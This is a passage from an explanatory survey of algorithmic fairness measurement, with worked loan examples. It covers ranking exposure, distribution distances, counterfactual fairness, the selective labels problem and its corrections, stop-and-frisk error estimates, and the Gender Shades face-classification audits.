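- Repayer and defaulter both from group B: 0.725
- Repayer from group A, defaulter from group B: 0.894
- Repayer from group B, defaulter from group A: 0.500

The score separates repayers from defaulters equally well within each group. But if the bank ranks all 2,000 applicants together, a repayer from group B is no more likely to rank above a defaulter from group A than below one, because repayers in group B have the same distribution of scores as defaulters in group A. Since the scores are calibrated, the cross-group gap of −0.394 reflects the difference in the groups' risks and is not in itself evidence of a double standard.

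Computing each AUC requires both repayers and defaulters, but a bootstrap sample from a small group may contain only one kind, which leaves the AUC undefined. The *meval* toolbox reduces this problem by resampling repayers and defaulters separately.

Positions in a ranked list get different amounts of attention, which Singh and Joachims (2018) measured as exposure, for lists such as job candidates shown to an employer. A common assumption is that position k gets attention worth 1/log₂(1+k), which is 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43 for the first four positions. If two candidates from group A with scores of 0.82 and 0.81 come first, and two from group B with 0.80 and 0.79 follow, average exposure is 0.82 in group A and 0.47 in group B. A difference of 0.02 in average score thus produces a gap of −0.35 in exposure. Putting both candidates from group B between the two from group A would reduce the gap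 to −0.15. These figures depend on the assumed attention, and if it is worth 1/k instead, the gap in the original order is −0.46.

Regression models predict an amount, such as a student's grades or the cost of someone's medical care. Auditors can compare the whole distribution of predictions in each group, for instance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which Sheng and colleagues give as a measure of statistical parity:

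max over r of |P(R≤r | A=a) − P(R≤r | A=b)|.

For the bank's scores this is 0.40, because 30% of group A and 70% of group B score 0.4 or less. It is also the largest gap in approval rates that any single threshold could produce. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0.20 here. It has the same units as the prediction, so for predicted medical costs it would be in dollars.

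Another approach estimates the ratio of the two groups' probability densities at each prediction, usually by training a second model to predict a person's group from R. To test how much the choice of second model affects the result, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, ranked 22 regression models by fairness on each of three datasets. Two simple versions of the second model, logistic and ridge regression, gave almost identical rankings. But two more flexible versions gave largely opposite rankings of the models for insurance costs (a correlation of −0.70), although both were estimating the same quantity. An auditor should therefore check a density-ratio result with more than one estimator.

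### Individuals and causes

The generalized entropy index measures inequality among individuals and does not need to know their groups. Speicher and colleagues adapted it from economics in 2018, and the fairness toolkits of IBM and LinkedIn include it. It gives each person i a benefit,

b(i) = Ŷ(i) − Y(i) + 1,

so a repayer whom the bank refuses gets 0, a person with a correct decision gets 1 and a defaulter with a loan gets 2. If μ is the average benefit, the index for n people is

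1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(b(i)/μ)^α − 1],

where the analyst chooses α, often 2. The original loan model makes 1,550 correct decisions, refuses 200 repayers and approves 250 defaulters, so μ is 1.025 and the index is 0.107. Unlike the consistency score, the index needs the true outcomes but no distance between people.

An analyst who knows each person's group can split the index into inequality within groups and inequality between them. The average benefit is 0.98 in group A and 1.07 in group B, so the between-group part is only 0.001. Nearly all the inequality is within groups, between people who got different kinds of decision.

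None of these measures shows whether a person's group caused the decision. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have had the same chance of approval had they belonged to another group. For a person in group a with recorded facts x, the condition is

P(Ŷ(A←b)=1 | x, A=a) = P(Ŷ(A←a)=1 | x, A=a),

where Ŷ(A←b) is the decision the person would have received as a member of group b.

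To test a decision for counterfactual fairness, an analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about how group membership affects the other facts about an applicant. Suppose a bank approves applicants who earn at least $40,000, and the analyst assumes that discrimination by employers lowers every income in group B by $10,000. Under that assumption, an applicant in group B who earns $35,000 would have earned $45,000 in group A. The bank would then have approved the loan, so rejecting the applicant violates counterfactual fairness.

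Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe a simpler test that changes only the recorded group. The applicant's income stays at $35,000 and the bank refuses the loan either way, so the decision passes. Any model that does not use group membership passes this test, even if it relies on facts that discrimination has shaped.

The fuller test's reliability depends on its causal model. Another analyst might attribute the income gap to age and find no violation in the same data, and nobody can observe one person in both groups to check which analyst is right. Kusner and colleagues applied the method to law students' grades. They assumed that race and sex affect a student's test scores but not an unobserved quantity they called knowledge, and predicted grades from an estimate of that knowledge.

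The table below lists what an auditor needs for each measure. Measures that use true outcomes can be affected by selective labels.

| Measure | What it needs | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup fairness (approval rates) | Groups, decisions | 0 to 0.25; 0 is equal |
| Differential fairness (approval rates) | Groups, decisions | 0 upwards; 0 is equal |
| Largest gap | Groups, decisions; outcomes for error rates | 0 to 1; 0 is equal |
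| Worst-group performance | Groups, decisions, outcomes | 0 to 1; higher is better |
| Significant excess | Groups, decisions, a confidence level; outcomes for error rates | 0 to 1; 0 means no proven gap |
| Sample-size measure | Error rates of two groups | Above 0; infinite is equal |
| AUC gap, within or across groups | Groups, scores, outcomes | −1 to 1; 0 is equal |
| Exposure gap | Groups, ranking, attention for each position | −1 to 1; 0 is equal |
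| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Groups, predictions | 0 to 1; 0 is equal |
| Wasserstein distance | Groups, predictions | 0 upwards, in the prediction's units |
| Generalized entropy index | Decisions, outcomes | 0 upwards; 0 is equal |
| Counterfactual fairness | Groups, recorded facts, the decision model, a causal model | Share of people whose decision would change, 0 to 1 |

### Which measures researchers use

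Most research still uses the older measures. Benítez-Peña and colleagues name statistical parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity as the most widely used, but give no counts. A 2022 survey by Fabris and colleagues found that the most popular datasets were Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records.

A measure's name does not reliably indicate what a study calculated. Benítez-Peña and colleagues print a formula for predictive parity that actually calculates the gap in true positive rates. Grazioso and colleagues found that researchers use both "equal opportunity" and "overall accuracy" as names for the same multi-class measure.

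Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, asked whether researchers need so many fairness measures. Only 13 of the 60 recent papers they reviewed used more than five. On each of seven datasets, they trained an ordinary model and two designed to reduce unfairness, and repeated this on 25 random splits. They calculated 26 measures of the models' decisions and four of the data itself, then grouped measures that rose and fell together. The decision measures formed seven clusters and the data measures formed three.

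They also labelled each result fair or unfair, using limits of 0.1 for differences and 0.8 to 1.2 for ratios. The share of the 26 measures on which the ordinary model was labelled unfair ranged from 23% for data about students' grades to 77% for data about Titanic passengers.

These percentages partly reflect the limits used to judge fairness. Six measures based on between-group entropy came out as fair in 40 of 42 cases. This is not surprising, because even the loan model, with its 11-point gap in approvals, has a between-group index of only 0.001. Another of the 26 measures was the overall approval rate, with an ideal value of 0, and it came out as unfair every time.

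In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (April 2026), Alsayed tried to express disagreement between fairness measures as a single number, the disagreement index. Alsayed used two face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, then divided people into four groups by the first letter of their names and compared the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. For each pair of measures, the index averages the differences in rescaled values and in group ranks across the groups. Zero means perfect agreement. As the decision threshold rose, the index fell from 1.14 to 1.10 for FaceNet and from 1.05 to 0.99 for ArcFace. Alsayed interprets these values as substantial disagreement.

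These numbers are weak evidence. Initials are not demographic groups, as Alsayed acknowledges. More seriously, the published formula combines accuracy, where higher is better, with error rates, where lower is better, without reversing either scale. In the study's own example table, the first group does best and the last does worst on all three measures, yet the formula gives an index of about 0.91. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong decisions reduces it to 0.02. The table also lists an accuracy of 90% for a group with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3%, which is impossible because those rates imply an accuracy between 95% and 97%.

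### A standard set or a choice for each case

Majumder and colleagues recommend deciding which kinds of fairness matter and then testing one measure from each relevant cluster. A small standard set would make studies easier to compare and make it harder for a developer to calculate dozens of measures and publish only the favourable ones. A developer could have done this with any of the study's seven datasets, because at least 23% of the measures labelled the ordinary model fair in each.

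However, their clusters are a poor basis for a standard set. One cluster contains both the statistical parity difference and the true positive rate difference because the two moved together in seven datasets. An auditor of the loan model who reported only one of them would find either a gap of −0.11 or no gap, depending on which one they chose.

Grazioso and colleagues argue that the fairness measure should suit the decision. If a disease is more common in one sex, doctors need to know whether a diagnosis is equally reliable in men and women, but they have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis. The EU's AI Act allows such choices because it requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias without specifying a measure.

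The choice of measure also depends on what people believe about the causes of group differences. Corbett-Davies and Goel would apply one threshold to everyone's estimated risk. Foulds and colleagues reply that this assumes society gives everyone the same opportunities, when poverty and racism may have caused the differences in risk. They usually prefer equal outcomes across groups, while allowing for legitimate differences such as which university department people apply to. Clustering measures by how they behave on seven datasets cannot settle this disagreement.

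Publishing the four counts in each group's confusion matrix would give readers most of the benefit of a standard set of measures without requiring the same measure in every case. Anyone can use these counts to calculate any measure that compares yes-or-no decisions between those groups, along with its standard error. A bank could choose its main measure before seeing the results and publish the counts for readers who would have chosen another.

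## Outcomes recorded only for people who were selected, from 2017

An auditor can compute a confusion matrix only for people whose outcomes are recorded. In courts and banks, earlier decisions determine who those people are. A judge who detains a defendant until trial can't learn whether the defendant would have fled, and a bank that refuses a loan can't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues studied how to evaluate a model on such data in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

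Whether an outcome is recorded can depend on the defendant's wealth as well as the judge's opinion of them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that American judges often set an amount of bail, and that defendants who can't raise the money stay in jail. Poor defendants are therefore missing from the outcome data more often than rich ones with the same risk of flight.

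The simplest response is to use only the people with recorded outcomes, which lenders call the "known good-bad" approach. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that this can be highly misleading for fairness measures in particular. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal opportunity gap among the people a model accepts is always 0, whatever the gap among all applicants, because the model has approved every repayer it is measured on.

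Among approved applicants, accuracy equals positive predictive value, so the loan model appears to have an accuracy gap of −0.147. The gap among all applicants is only −0.010.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues asked whether a model would make better bail decisions than judges. Their method, contraction, avoids guessing the missing outcomes. It works only if the court assigns cases to judges at random and the judges differ in how many defendants they release.

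Suppose each judge hears 1,000 cases. The most lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail to appear in court. A stricter judge releases 700, of whom 130 fail to appear. The following steps compare the model with the stricter judge.

1. Take the most lenient judge's 1,000 cases. The court knows the outcomes of the 900 released defendants.
2. Rank those 900 by the model's estimate of their risk.
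3. Detain the riskiest until only 700 remain free, the number the stricter judge released. The lenient judge had already detained 100 people, so the model detains another 200.
4. Count the failures among the 700 and divide by all 1,000 cases.

If 90 of the 180 people who failed to appear are among the 200 whom the model detains, 90 failures remain and the failure rate is 0.09. The stricter judge's rate is 0.13. The difference is almost three standard errors from zero, so the model does better than the judge at the same release rate.

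The comparison works even if the judges relied on facts that nobody recorded, such as a defendant's manner in court. Random assignment makes the two caseloads alike apart from chance, and the court has observed what happened to all 700 people. But contraction can't evaluate a model that would release more than 90% of defendants. It also counts the lenient judge's 100 detainees as detained even if the model would have released some of them, in which case the result reflects both the judge's decisions and the model's.

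Lakkaraju and colleagues applied contraction to data from criminal justice, health care and insurance. The method's accuracy depends on how many cases the most lenient decision-maker handled, how many of those people were approved or released, and how often the model agrees with that decision-maker.

Contraction measures failure rates, not gaps between groups. An auditor could repeat the four steps for each group, but would learn only how often released members of each group fail to appear. The dispute over COMPAS concerned harmless people whom the score flagged. In the example, 110 of the 200 people whom the model detains appeared in court, but nobody knows how many of the other 100 detainees would have, so the share of harmless defendants detained could be from 15% to 26%.

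Other methods also use random assignment. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats it as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects who is selected but does not otherwise affect the outcome. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on research by Ben-Michael and colleagues, describes randomised trials that compare two ways of deciding, such as a person working alone and a person with AI assistance. The method assumes that the way a decision is reached affects the outcome only through the decision itself.

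Under that assumption, a bank could compare two models without any outcomes for refused applicants. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 applicants from group B to each model. The first model approves 320 people who repay and the second approves 280. Both samples should contain about the same number of repayers, so the first model's true positive rate is about 1.14 times the second's, although the bank doesn't know either rate. The bank can't use the same calculation to compare group A with group B, because their base rates may differ.

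### Equal rates in the records, unequal rates among applicants

Hardt and colleagues had proposed setting a separate threshold for each group so that true positive rates match. A bank can match these rates only among people whose outcomes it has recorded. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, examined how this adjustment performs in the target population.

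For example, suppose the bank's calibrated scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and its loan officers used to approve members of group A with scores of 0.4 or more but required 0.6 from members of group B. The bank's records then cover 580 of the 600 people in group A who would repay, but only 200 of the 400 in group B. The bank then introduces a single threshold of 0.6 and later adjusts it to satisfy equal opportunity on its records.

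| | Single threshold, group A | Single threshold, group B | Adjusted, group A | Adjusted, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 500 | 200 | 500 | 172 |
| True positive rate in the records | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The single threshold seems to favour group B in the records, because every recorded repayer in that group has a score of at least 0.6. The bank therefore refuses some members of group B at random until the recorded rates match. This widens the actual gap from −0.33 to −0.40.

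Kallus and Zhou give a general formula for the gap that remains. Let t be a group's true positive rate among all applicants and t* its rate in the records. If the bank has made t* equal in the two groups, the remaining gap is

(t − t*) in group B − (t − t*) in group A.

In the example, this is (0.43 − 0.86) − (0.83 − 0.86), or −0.40. The adjustment works only if both rates change by the same amount from the records to the full population.

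Kallus and Zhou then ask when the remaining gap will harm the group that the old decisions harmed. It certainly will if the recorded repayers have lower scores than all repayers in group A and higher scores than all repayers in group B. That is unlikely at a bank, since any sensible lender prefers high scores in both groups. A weaker condition, which fits lending better, allows the recorded repayers to have higher scores in both groups. It requires that the true positive rate drop more in group B when all repayers are counted, throughout a range that contains both groups' thresholds. Kallus and Zhou say that group A has received more "benefit of the doubt", because the lender looked further down the list of that group's creditworthy applicants.

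To illustrate this, they simulated 100,000 loan applicants, recording each applicant's number of bank accounts and missed payments. Whenever they adjusted a model to have equal true positive rates across groups on the recorded loans, at any level between 0.58 and 0.95, it further disadvantaged the disadvantaged group among all applicants.

### Stop and frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou also studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched people in the street. The police have records only of people they stopped. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on stops for suspected possession of a weapon and treated it as a tool for choosing whom to search. Y=1 means the person had no weapon, so a false negative is an innocent person whom the model targets. They adjusted one version to satisfy equal opportunity and another to satisfy equalized odds, then estimated the error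 rates for the city's whole population.

| | White | Black | Black Hispanic | White Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity: innocent people targeted, stop data | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Equal opportunity: innocent people targeted, city | 11% | 14% | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Equalized odds: innocent people targeted, stop data | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Equalized odds: innocent people targeted, city | 15% | 17% | 19% | 22% | 17% |
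| Equalized odds: armed people missed, stop data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Equalized odds: armed people missed, city | 22% | 15% | 15% | 12% | 18% |

Both versions are fair in the stop data but unfair in the estimates for the city. Under equalized odds, white people are the least likely to be searched when innocent and the most likely to avoid a search when armed.

To compute the city figures, Kallus and Zhou weighted each combination of police precinct and race by its share of the city's population, taken from a 2010 census survey, divided by its share of the stops. A combination with 2% of the residents and 0.5% of the stops gets a weight of 4. They capped the weights at 10, so the groups that police stopped least may still count for too little.

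The weights also assume that, within a precinct and racial group, everything else in the records, including sex and 30 possible reasons for suspicion, has the same distribution among residents as among the people police stopped. This is hard to believe, because officers stopped people for looking suspicious and most residents give them no reason for suspicion. The study is good evidence that equal error rates in stop data can conceal unequal ones elsewhere, but the 20% for white Hispanic people is a rough estimate.

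### Reweighting

Weights are easier to justify for loans, because a bank has the applications of the people it refused. Suppose its model approves 470 applicants from group B and refuses 530. The bank knows the outcomes of everyone approved and of a random half of those refused, perhaps because another lender accepted them. Its records then contain 320 true positives, 150 false positives, 40 false negatives and 225 true negatives.

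The true positive rate appears to be 320/360, or 0.89, but is actually 0.80. The false positive rate appears to be 150/375, or 0.40, but is actually 0.25. If group A's records are complete, the auditor sees gaps of +0.09 and +0.15 between the groups, although neither gap exists.

To correct this, the bank gives each person with a recorded outcome a weight of

w = 1 / P(S=1 | recorded facts, A),

where S=1 now means that the person's outcome is on record. If one in w people of a certain kind has a recorded outcome, each of them must stand for w people. Missing at random ensures that this holds separately for repayers and defaulters, since neither is more likely to have an outcome on record. The estimate for a group is then

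true positive rate = (total weight of approved repayers) / (total weight of all repayers).

Approved applicants have a weight of 1, and refused applicants with outcomes have a weight of 2. The 40 false negatives become 80, the 225 true negatives become 450, and the rates return to 0.80 and 0.25.

When the chance of having a recorded outcome varies from person to person, the bank can estimate it with a model such as logistic regression. The estimated rate is unreliable when these chances are small. If one in 20 refused applicants had a recorded outcome, the bank would expect to see 4 repayers among them, each with a weight of 20. If it saw 2, the estimated rate would be 0.89, and if it saw 6, the rate would be 0.73. Differences this large often occur by chance.

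### Predicting the missing outcomes

Imputation fills in the missing outcomes instead, as lenders do in reject inference. Of the 265 refused applicants with outcomes, 40 repaid, or 15.1%. Applying this rate to the other 265 adds 40 more repayers and again gives a true positive rate of 0.80.

The predictions must be right for each group separately. Suppose the bank has no outcomes for refused applicants in either group and buys a prediction from a credit bureau. The bureau correctly predicts that 21% of the 950 refused applicants would repay, but does not distinguish between the groups. The actual figures are 28.6% in group A and 15.1% in group B.

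| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers among refused applicants, actual | 120 | 80 | |
| Repayers among refused applicants, predicted | 88 | 112 | |
| Base rate, actual | 0.600 | 0.400 | −0.200 |
| Base rate, with predictions | 0.568 | 0.432 | −0.137 |
| True positive rate, actual | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| True positive rate, with predictions | 0.844 | 0.741 | −0.103 |

The predictions are right on average and still produce a gap of 10 points. Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for such errors. If r is the share of a group that the bank refuses and ε is the predicted minus the actual repayment rate among those people, then

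apparent base rate gap = actual gap + (rε in group B − rε in group A).

The same prediction error therefore matters more in a group with more refusals. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to shrink the apparent gap may do so by exploiting these errors, without making the decisions fairer. Keeping both the apparent gap and the bracketed term within 0.05, for example, guarantees that the actual base rate gap is at most 0.10. The bank can observe the apparent gap, but has to estimate the error among refused applicants from the people it accepted.

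A hospital may make a cruder mistake by treating patients without a test result as healthy. In the loan example, this would mean counting the 265 refused applicants without recorded outcomes as defaulters, which would leave the true positive rate at 0.89. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) deals with groups that doctors test at different rates. Its method alternates between estimating the missing outcomes and refitting the model. On artificial data and a sepsis identification task, it reduced differences between groups compared with other methods, without making the model worse at separating sick patients from healthy ones.

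Coston and colleagues used predicted outcomes to find out how much of a model's gap is avoidable. They search among all models whose average error is at most slightly higher than the current model's, and look for the one with the smallest gap:

minimise the gap, subject to error ≤ (1 + δ) × error of the current model.

A regulator could use the result when a bank defends a gap as a business necessity. The defence is weak if another model predicts almost as well with a smaller gap. In a test on credit data, predicting outcomes for applicants without loans led to models with smaller gaps than reweighting did. Coston and colleagues also found that COMPAS had a larger gap between Black and white defendants than any of the similarly good models.

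### Doubly robust estimates

Reweighting requires the right chance of having a recorded outcome, and imputation requires the right prediction. A doubly robust estimate uses both and is correct, apart from sampling error, if either one is. If q is the predicted chance that a person would repay, the estimated number of repayers among the refused applicants is

Σ q + Σ w(Y − q).

The first sum covers all refused applicants. The second covers only those with outcomes and corrects the predictions by the errors found among them.

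Suppose the bank wrongly predicts that 30% of refused applicants in group B would repay. The first sum is 530 × 0.30, or 159. Among the 265 applicants with outcomes, the prediction is too high by 79.5 − 40, or 39.5 people. With the correct weight of 2, the second sum is −79, so the estimate is 159 − 79, or 80, which is correct.

| Method | Both right | Weight of 3 instead of 2 | Prediction of 30% instead of 15.1% | Both wrong |
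|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 80 repayers (0.80) | 120 (0.73) | 80 (0.80) | 120 (0.73) |
| Imputation | 80 (0.80) | 80 (0.80) | 119.5 (0.73) | 119.5 (0.73) |
| Doubly robust | 80 (0.80) | 80 (0.80) | 80 (0.80) | 40.5 (0.89) |

The figures in brackets are the resulting true positive rates. The doubly robust estimate offers no protection when both inputs are wrong, and here it is no better than the uncorrected rate.

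### Unrecorded facts and people nobody approved

All three methods assume that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts. Suppose instead that half of group B's refused applicants have recorded outcomes because loan officers overruled the model after interviewing them. The officers were good judges of character and chose 60 of the 80 repayers, but the data contain nothing about the interviews.

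Without correction, the true positive rate would be 320/380, or 0.84. Reweighting turns the 60 repayers into 120 and gives 0.73, which is further from the actual 0.80. Imputation also gives 0.73, because it applies the same repayment rate to the applicants whom the officers turned down. The doubly robust estimate combines the two mistakes and also gives 0.73. The three methods agree, so the bank can't discover the error by comparing them. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal it either. Heckman's model allows for unrecorded facts, but it requires assumptions about their distribution.

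The methods can fail even when everything relevant is recorded. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that the methods require every kind of person to have some chance of selection, which is often not the case. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, in which case courts there cannot learn how often such people would flee, however many cases they hear.

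Suppose the bank never lends to anyone who has been bankrupt. Of the 530 refused applicants in group B, 130 have been bankrupt, and 10 of those 130 would repay. The other 400 include 70 who would repay, and the bank has outcomes for a random half of these 400.

Reweighting recovers the 70 repayers and gives a true positive rate of 0.82. That is correct for applicants who have never been bankrupt, but it leaves applicants who have been bankrupt out of the target population, although nobody decided to exclude them. Imputation keeps them and assumes that they would repay at the same 17.5% rate as the other refused applicants, which gives a true positive rate of 0.78. The doubly robust estimate is also 0.78, because there are no outcomes for these applicants that could be used to correct the prediction. The actual rate is 0.80.

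*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy that a model can achieve. The data determine these trade-offs if outcomes are missing at random and every kind of person has a sufficient chance of selection. If judges based their decisions on unrecorded facts, the data only narrow the trade-offs to a range.

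### Using what experts know

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in the missing outcomes of people whom experts almost never select. Their reasoning is that when experts almost always make the same decision about a certain kind of case, the experts are probably right. The analyst first trains a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the predicted chance of selection is below a small limit, such as 5%, the analyst fills in the outcome that the experts evidently expected. The remaining cases can then be reweighted.

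They tested this on reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the outcome is whether the authorities place the child outside the home within two years. On the real data the method made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers were rarely this consistent about the reports they rejected. The researchers then altered the data so that workers rejected many more reports, always correctly. A model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the rejected ones, but tests on investigated reports alone didn't reveal the problem.

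The altered data represent the case in which the experts are right. If a bank had always refused people from a certain neighbourhood, the same method would record all of them as defaulters, and a new model that refused them too would look perfectly accurate for this group. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) also simulated experts with a shared bias. Combining expert decisions with recorded outcomes worked best in every case except the one in which the approach was known to fail.

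Outside facts about the whole population are often safer to rely on. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studies 54,746 younger British women, 51% of whom had a mammogram within ten years. Of those tested, 3% were diagnosed with breast cancer. If the rate among all such women is 2% according to national statistics, the rate among the untested must be about 1%, regardless of what doctors noticed about their patients.

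Balachandar and colleagues build this constraint into a model in which unrecorded facts can affect both testing and disease. Heckman's model is a special case of theirs. A second constraint is that some recorded fact, such as height, affects a woman's chance of being tested only through her risk of cancer. On 200 artificial datasets, each constraint made nearly all the model's estimates more precise and accurate. The researchers generated those datasets from the model, so the results don't show how well the model works when its other assumptions are wrong.

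For the loan model, the first constraint alone is enough to calculate the true positive rate, even without outcomes for anyone the bank refused. If the bank knows that 40% of group B's 1,000 applicants would repay, there are 400 repayers. It saw 320 approved applicants from the group repay, so the true positive rate is 0.80. But the 40% must describe applicants to this bank. If the bank used a figure of 45% from a national survey, it would calculate a rate of 0.71.

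### Random approvals

A bank can also obtain the missing outcomes by lending to some of the people its model refuses. Choosing them at random removes both causes of failure, because nothing unrecorded can then influence the choice and every kind of applicant has a known chance of selection.

Suppose the bank approves a random tenth of the refused applicants, 42 from group A and 53 from group B, and gives each a weight of 10. It should expect 20 of these 95 people to repay and 75 to default, which would raise total defaults from 250 to 325. The estimated gap in true positive rates would have a standard error of about 0.06, so a 95% interval would extend about 0.12 on either side. Halving the interval's width would take about three times as many trial loans, of which about 230 would default.

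The bank can reduce the cost by choosing which applicants to experiment with. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, a guide to methods that combine predictions with a smaller number of known outcomes, recommends collecting outcomes where they are most informative. For a lender, this often means applicants just below the threshold, whose outcomes are hardest to predict. These applicants also default less often than other refused applicants. Everyone else still needs some chance of a loan, and the bank must record each person's chance to calculate the weights.

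Without experiments, a model's mistakes can perpetuate themselves. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) notes that a lender who updates a model only on accepted people may end up with a poor rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a minimal example with one recorded fact, x. Any model that gives x a positive weight accepts only people with x=1, and all of them succeed. However often the decision-maker retrains the model on these people, the data contain nothing about anyone else.

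Valdrighi and colleagues build exploration into an algorithm that makes repeated decisions while applicants' circumstances change in response to those decisions. The algorithm estimates its prediction error from everyone accepted under any earlier version of its rule. If one kind of applicant has a 10% chance of approval in each of five rounds, the chance of at least one approval is 41%, so the weights are less extreme than they would be after one round. In partly simulated environments, the algorithm was about as fair as one that had access to every true outcome.

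Whether random selection is acceptable depends on whom it harms. A bank that lends at random bears much of the loss from the extra defaults, although borrowers who default may damage their credit records. A court that released defendants at random would put the public at risk. In policing, outcomes come from searches. If the police searched a random sample of New Yorkers, the results would reveal the error rates that Kallus and Zhou could only estimate, but many innocent people would be searched.

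## Who is in the benchmark datasets, 2018 to 2026

Few researchers can complete their data by lending money or searching people at random. Most download a benchmark, a public dataset on which many teams test their methods, so its creators' choice of whom to include can affect hundreds of published results.

### Faces in Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined whether commercial programs that classify people in photographs as men or women work equally well on light and dark skin. Buolamwini and Gebru first labelled the people in two existing benchmarks using a six-point scale of skin types from dermatology. The three lighter types made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, and 86.2% of the 2,194 people they could label in Adience. IJB-A contained only 22 darker-skinned women.

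The way researchers collected photographs may have made such imbalances worse. Most large face benchmarks contain only photographs in which an automatic detector had found a face. If a detector tends to overlook dark faces in poor light, the ones it misses never enter the benchmark, although they are probably the hardest for later programs. Selection then depends on both group and difficulty, and no one can see this in the finished dataset. IJB-A avoided the problem because it was built without a detector.

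Buolamwini and Gebru built a benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because their parliaments have many women and most people in the African countries have much darker skin than most people in the Nordic ones. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type. In 2017 they ran programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the portraits.

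| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% | 100% |
| Share of Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Share of the new benchmark | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Microsoft, error rate | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++, error rate | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
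| IBM, error rate | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The overall error rate depends heavily on the mix of people. If IBM's program made errors at the same rates on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix, its overall error rate would be 5.1% instead of 12.1%. Microsoft's would be 2.2% instead of 6.3%. (Real error rates on IJB-A could well be higher, because its photographs vary more in pose and lighting.)

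A benchmark's mix of groups affects how precisely each group's error rate can be measured, but does not distort the rate itself. An error rate of 34.7% has a standard error of 10 percentage points when measured on 22 darker-skinned women, and 3 points when measured on the 271 in the new benchmark.

*Gender Shades* describes its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but its figures for women, men and everyone are consistent with one another only if each is the share of that group the program misclassified. For women, that share is one minus the true positive rate. The difference matters because adding men to a benchmark changes the positive predictive value for women but not the true positive rate.

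Skin type and country also overlap almost completely in the new benchmark, where 86% of the African politicians have darker skin and 97% of the European ones have lighter skin. Worse photographs from African parliaments could therefore have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South Africans, who had good-quality portraits and included people of both skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Photograph quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the South African data included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the 95% interval for their error rate extends to 12% even though none were misclassified.

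### Face programs and benchmarks after 2018

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 points for Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's and Kairos's systems, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. Part of the improvement may be specific to this benchmark, because the original study described it in enough detail for a company to rebuild it.

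IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas the independent audit found 17.0%. IBM had counted only the photographs that its program classified with at least 99% confidence. Such a threshold removes the hardest cases from the test set, and removes more of them from the group for which the program's confidence is lowest. The independent audit had a milder form of the same problem because it left out photographs in which a program detected no face.

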